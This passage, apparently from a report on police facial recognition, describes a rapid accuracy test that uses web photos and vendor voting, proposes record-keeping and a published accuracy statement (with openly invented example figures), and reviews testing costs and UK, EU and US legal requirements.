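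Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, use real faces without anybody having to label them. Their method is for one-to-one comparison, and it gets its labels from the very services it tests:

1. The tester makes a list of names and searches the web for recently published pictures of each person. Recent pictures are less likely to have been in the services' training data.
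2. Each service scores pairs of pictures found under the same name.
3. Pictures of the right person should nearly all resemble one another, while stray pictures of friends or rivals should not. The method puts the scores in a grid and uses the grid's leading eigenvector, a list with one number per picture, to pick out the largest group of mutually similar faces.
4. The services vote on which pictures belong to that group, and the majority decides the labels.
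5. The tester treats the labels as ground truth and calculates each service's FMR and FNMR.

Knott and colleagues tried this on Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram, using pictures of 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes. To check the automatic labels, one of the researchers labelled every picture by hand, which took 200 hours. The two sets of labels agreed for about 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures. Luxand and Face++ were markedly less accurate than the other three. Verigram did best on celebrities, and Amazon was slightly ahead on athletes. All five did worse on the athletes, who were often grimacing or wearing goggles.

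Amazon's and Verigram's algorithms also made markedly more errors on Asian women among the celebrities. But that group included only ten people, and the athletes showed a different pattern, so Knott and colleagues suspect that the choice of pictures, rather than the algorithms, caused the extra errors.

The method is good enough to tell a strong service from a weak one, but a label error of 2% is large compared with the miss rates of the leading algorithms, which are well below 1% on good photographs. The method also drops the cases most interesting to police, because it keeps only pictures in which every service finds exactly one face and discards names for which no clear group emerges. The first of these steps cut about 223,000 athlete pictures to 58,600. Knott and colleagues say that their estimates are slightly too favourable and that the method doesn't suit very low-resolution pictures.

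The test may be most useful for detecting changes in a cloud service. A run takes between a day and four weeks, so a customer could repeat it.

### What police should record and publish

A good test soon goes out of date if nobody records what happens afterwards. For every search, including those that find nobody, a force should keep

- the original picture, any edited version and the number of pixels between the eyes,
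- the gallery, software version, threshold and length of the candidate list,
- all the candidates with their scores,
- who reviewed them, what each reviewer decided and why, and whether the second reviewer knew the first one's answer,
- what other evidence the investigators had, and whether they found it before or after the match, and
- how the case ended for anyone the operators named, and how the police know.

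The force could use these records and a test to publish a one-page accuracy statement. This example uses invented figures for an imaginary force. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use | CCTV stills, searched against 2 million custody photographs and reviewed by one trained operator |
| System | Version 5.2, installed in March 2026; top 50 faces, no threshold |
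| Test | Independent laboratory, May 2026; stills from solved cases, with nobody repeated within a row |
| Offender in the gallery (1,000 searches) | Software listed the right person in 900 (88–92%). Operators named the right person in 700 (67–73%) and a wrong one in 20 (1.3–3.1%). |
| Offender not in the gallery (3,000 searches) | Software returned 50 wrong faces every time. Operators named someone in 60 (1.6–2.6%). |
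| Differences between groups, offender not in the gallery | Highest for Black women, 10 of 250 (2.2–7.2%); lowest for white men, 9 of 900 (0.5–1.9%) |
| Casework in the past year | 5,000 searches and 900 names passed on, of which other evidence confirmed 500 and disproved 45, with 355 unresolved. Police arrested and later cleared six people. |
| Estimated share of names that are wrong | About 11% |
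| Not tested | Doorbell cameras, edited pictures, children |

The 11% comes from combining the test with the casework. In the test, operators named somebody in 72% of searches when the offender was in the gallery and in 2% when the offender wasn't. In real work they named somebody in 18% of searches. If s is the share of real searches in which the offender is in the gallery, then

18% = s × 72% + (1 − s) × 2%

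which gives s ≈ 23%. So a force with good test results can estimate how often the offender is in its database, which ordinary police records don't reveal. Operators named a wrong person in 2% of searches of both kinds, which makes about 100 of the 900 names. The estimate fails if real pictures are harder than the test pictures, so it helps to compare it with the known outcomes. There, 45 of the 545 resolved names were wrong, or 8%.

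The force should report the unresolved names separately. If it counted all 355 as correct, it could report that 5% of names were wrong, but the true share would be 44% if all 355 were wrong.

A statement of error rates for live cameras would also need to include the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlist, how often the system missed volunteers in a test, and the number of alerts that officers never checked.

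### Privacy, cost, secrecy and updates

A test of this kind uses pictures of suspects, victims and bystanders who never agreed to take part. Recruiting volunteers only partly avoids the problem. The 401 volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's dataset consented to further police evaluations, but the dataset also contains about 180,000 custody photographs and video of passers-by, and the laboratory's report mentions no consent from those people. Footage of volunteers also can't fully replace the bad footage police get from shops. One solution is for an independent laboratory to hold the casework pictures under strict access rules and publish only totals. Canmetin and colleagues similarly want researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments.

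NIST has a good reason to keep its test pictures secret, but Knott and colleagues complain that the secrecy stops outsiders from checking the tests for flaws. Letting outside auditors inspect the pictures without taking copies would solve most of this problem.

Cost is a serious obstacle to rigorous evaluation. People interviewed by Oswald and colleagues said it can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to accept the supplier's assurances instead. Oswald and colleagues found that the 43 forces in England and Wales often try to solve the same problems separately, and suggest funding tests nationally or licensing university laboratories to do them. That would work well for retrospective search, because the forces share the Police National Database and its algorithm. Each force would still have to test its own operators and, for live recognition, its own cameras.

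Suppliers can keep their code secret, but the force needs a contract that lets outsiders test the product and publish the results.

Software updates are harder to handle because a supplier can always say that a bad result applies to an old version. Corsight changed its algorithm after the Cambridge study. The laboratory can run its stored pictures through each new version at fairly low cost, and repeat the expensive tests with human operators only if the candidate lists change much. Until the new version has been through that rerun, the force should keep using the one that passed.

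A police force could start keeping records next week, though the full programme might take a year or more. Police could fairly object to the full programme on the grounds that offenders would go free while researchers design the perfect study, but that is a weak excuse for not keeping records.

### What the law requires

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that police technologies in England and Wales must be rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender or race. A legal code of practice would set standards, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over the work of existing oversight bodies.

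These proposals are for a law that hasn't yet reached Parliament, and the announcement covers bias more clearly than accuracy. A system with equally high error rates for every group would pass a test for bias alone. The announcement also doesn't mention testing the operators. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether a particular use works, how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

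In March, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police must use the settings at which a test found no significant bias, and how many people they had arrested after a mistaken match. The November announcement includes no answer to either question. Requiring forces to test their systems does little good if they can pass at one threshold and then use another.

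Oswald and colleagues propose a stricter system, in which a regulator would certify the software for live recognition and for any use as evidence, and approve each use in advance. For ordinary retrospective searches, a force would only have to register its own evaluation and follow a code. That seems too lenient, given that most of the known wrongful arrests began with a retrospective search. Canmetin and colleagues suggest legally binding thresholds for "sufficient accuracy". Such a law would have to limit both wrong names and misses, because a force can always reduce one by allowing more of the other.

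The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats remote biometric identification as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Police also need authorisation for most retrospective searches for suspects and must report on their use of these searches every year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Even in full force, these duties leave most of the testing to the developer and don't require the police to measure how often the two reviewers are wrong.

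The United States has no federal accuracy standard for police face searches, and state laws vary. Virginia lets police use only software that has reached at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between groups. This closely resembles the law Gerchick and Cagle imagined and has the flaw they described, because the officer can still pick the wrong face from the list. Washington State goes further by requiring suppliers to make independent testing possible and agencies to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Agencies must also explain how they will deal with error rates above 1%, but the law doesn't specify which error rate. If it were the false match rate for a single comparison, a system with a 1% rate would return about 10,000 strangers from a gallery of a million.
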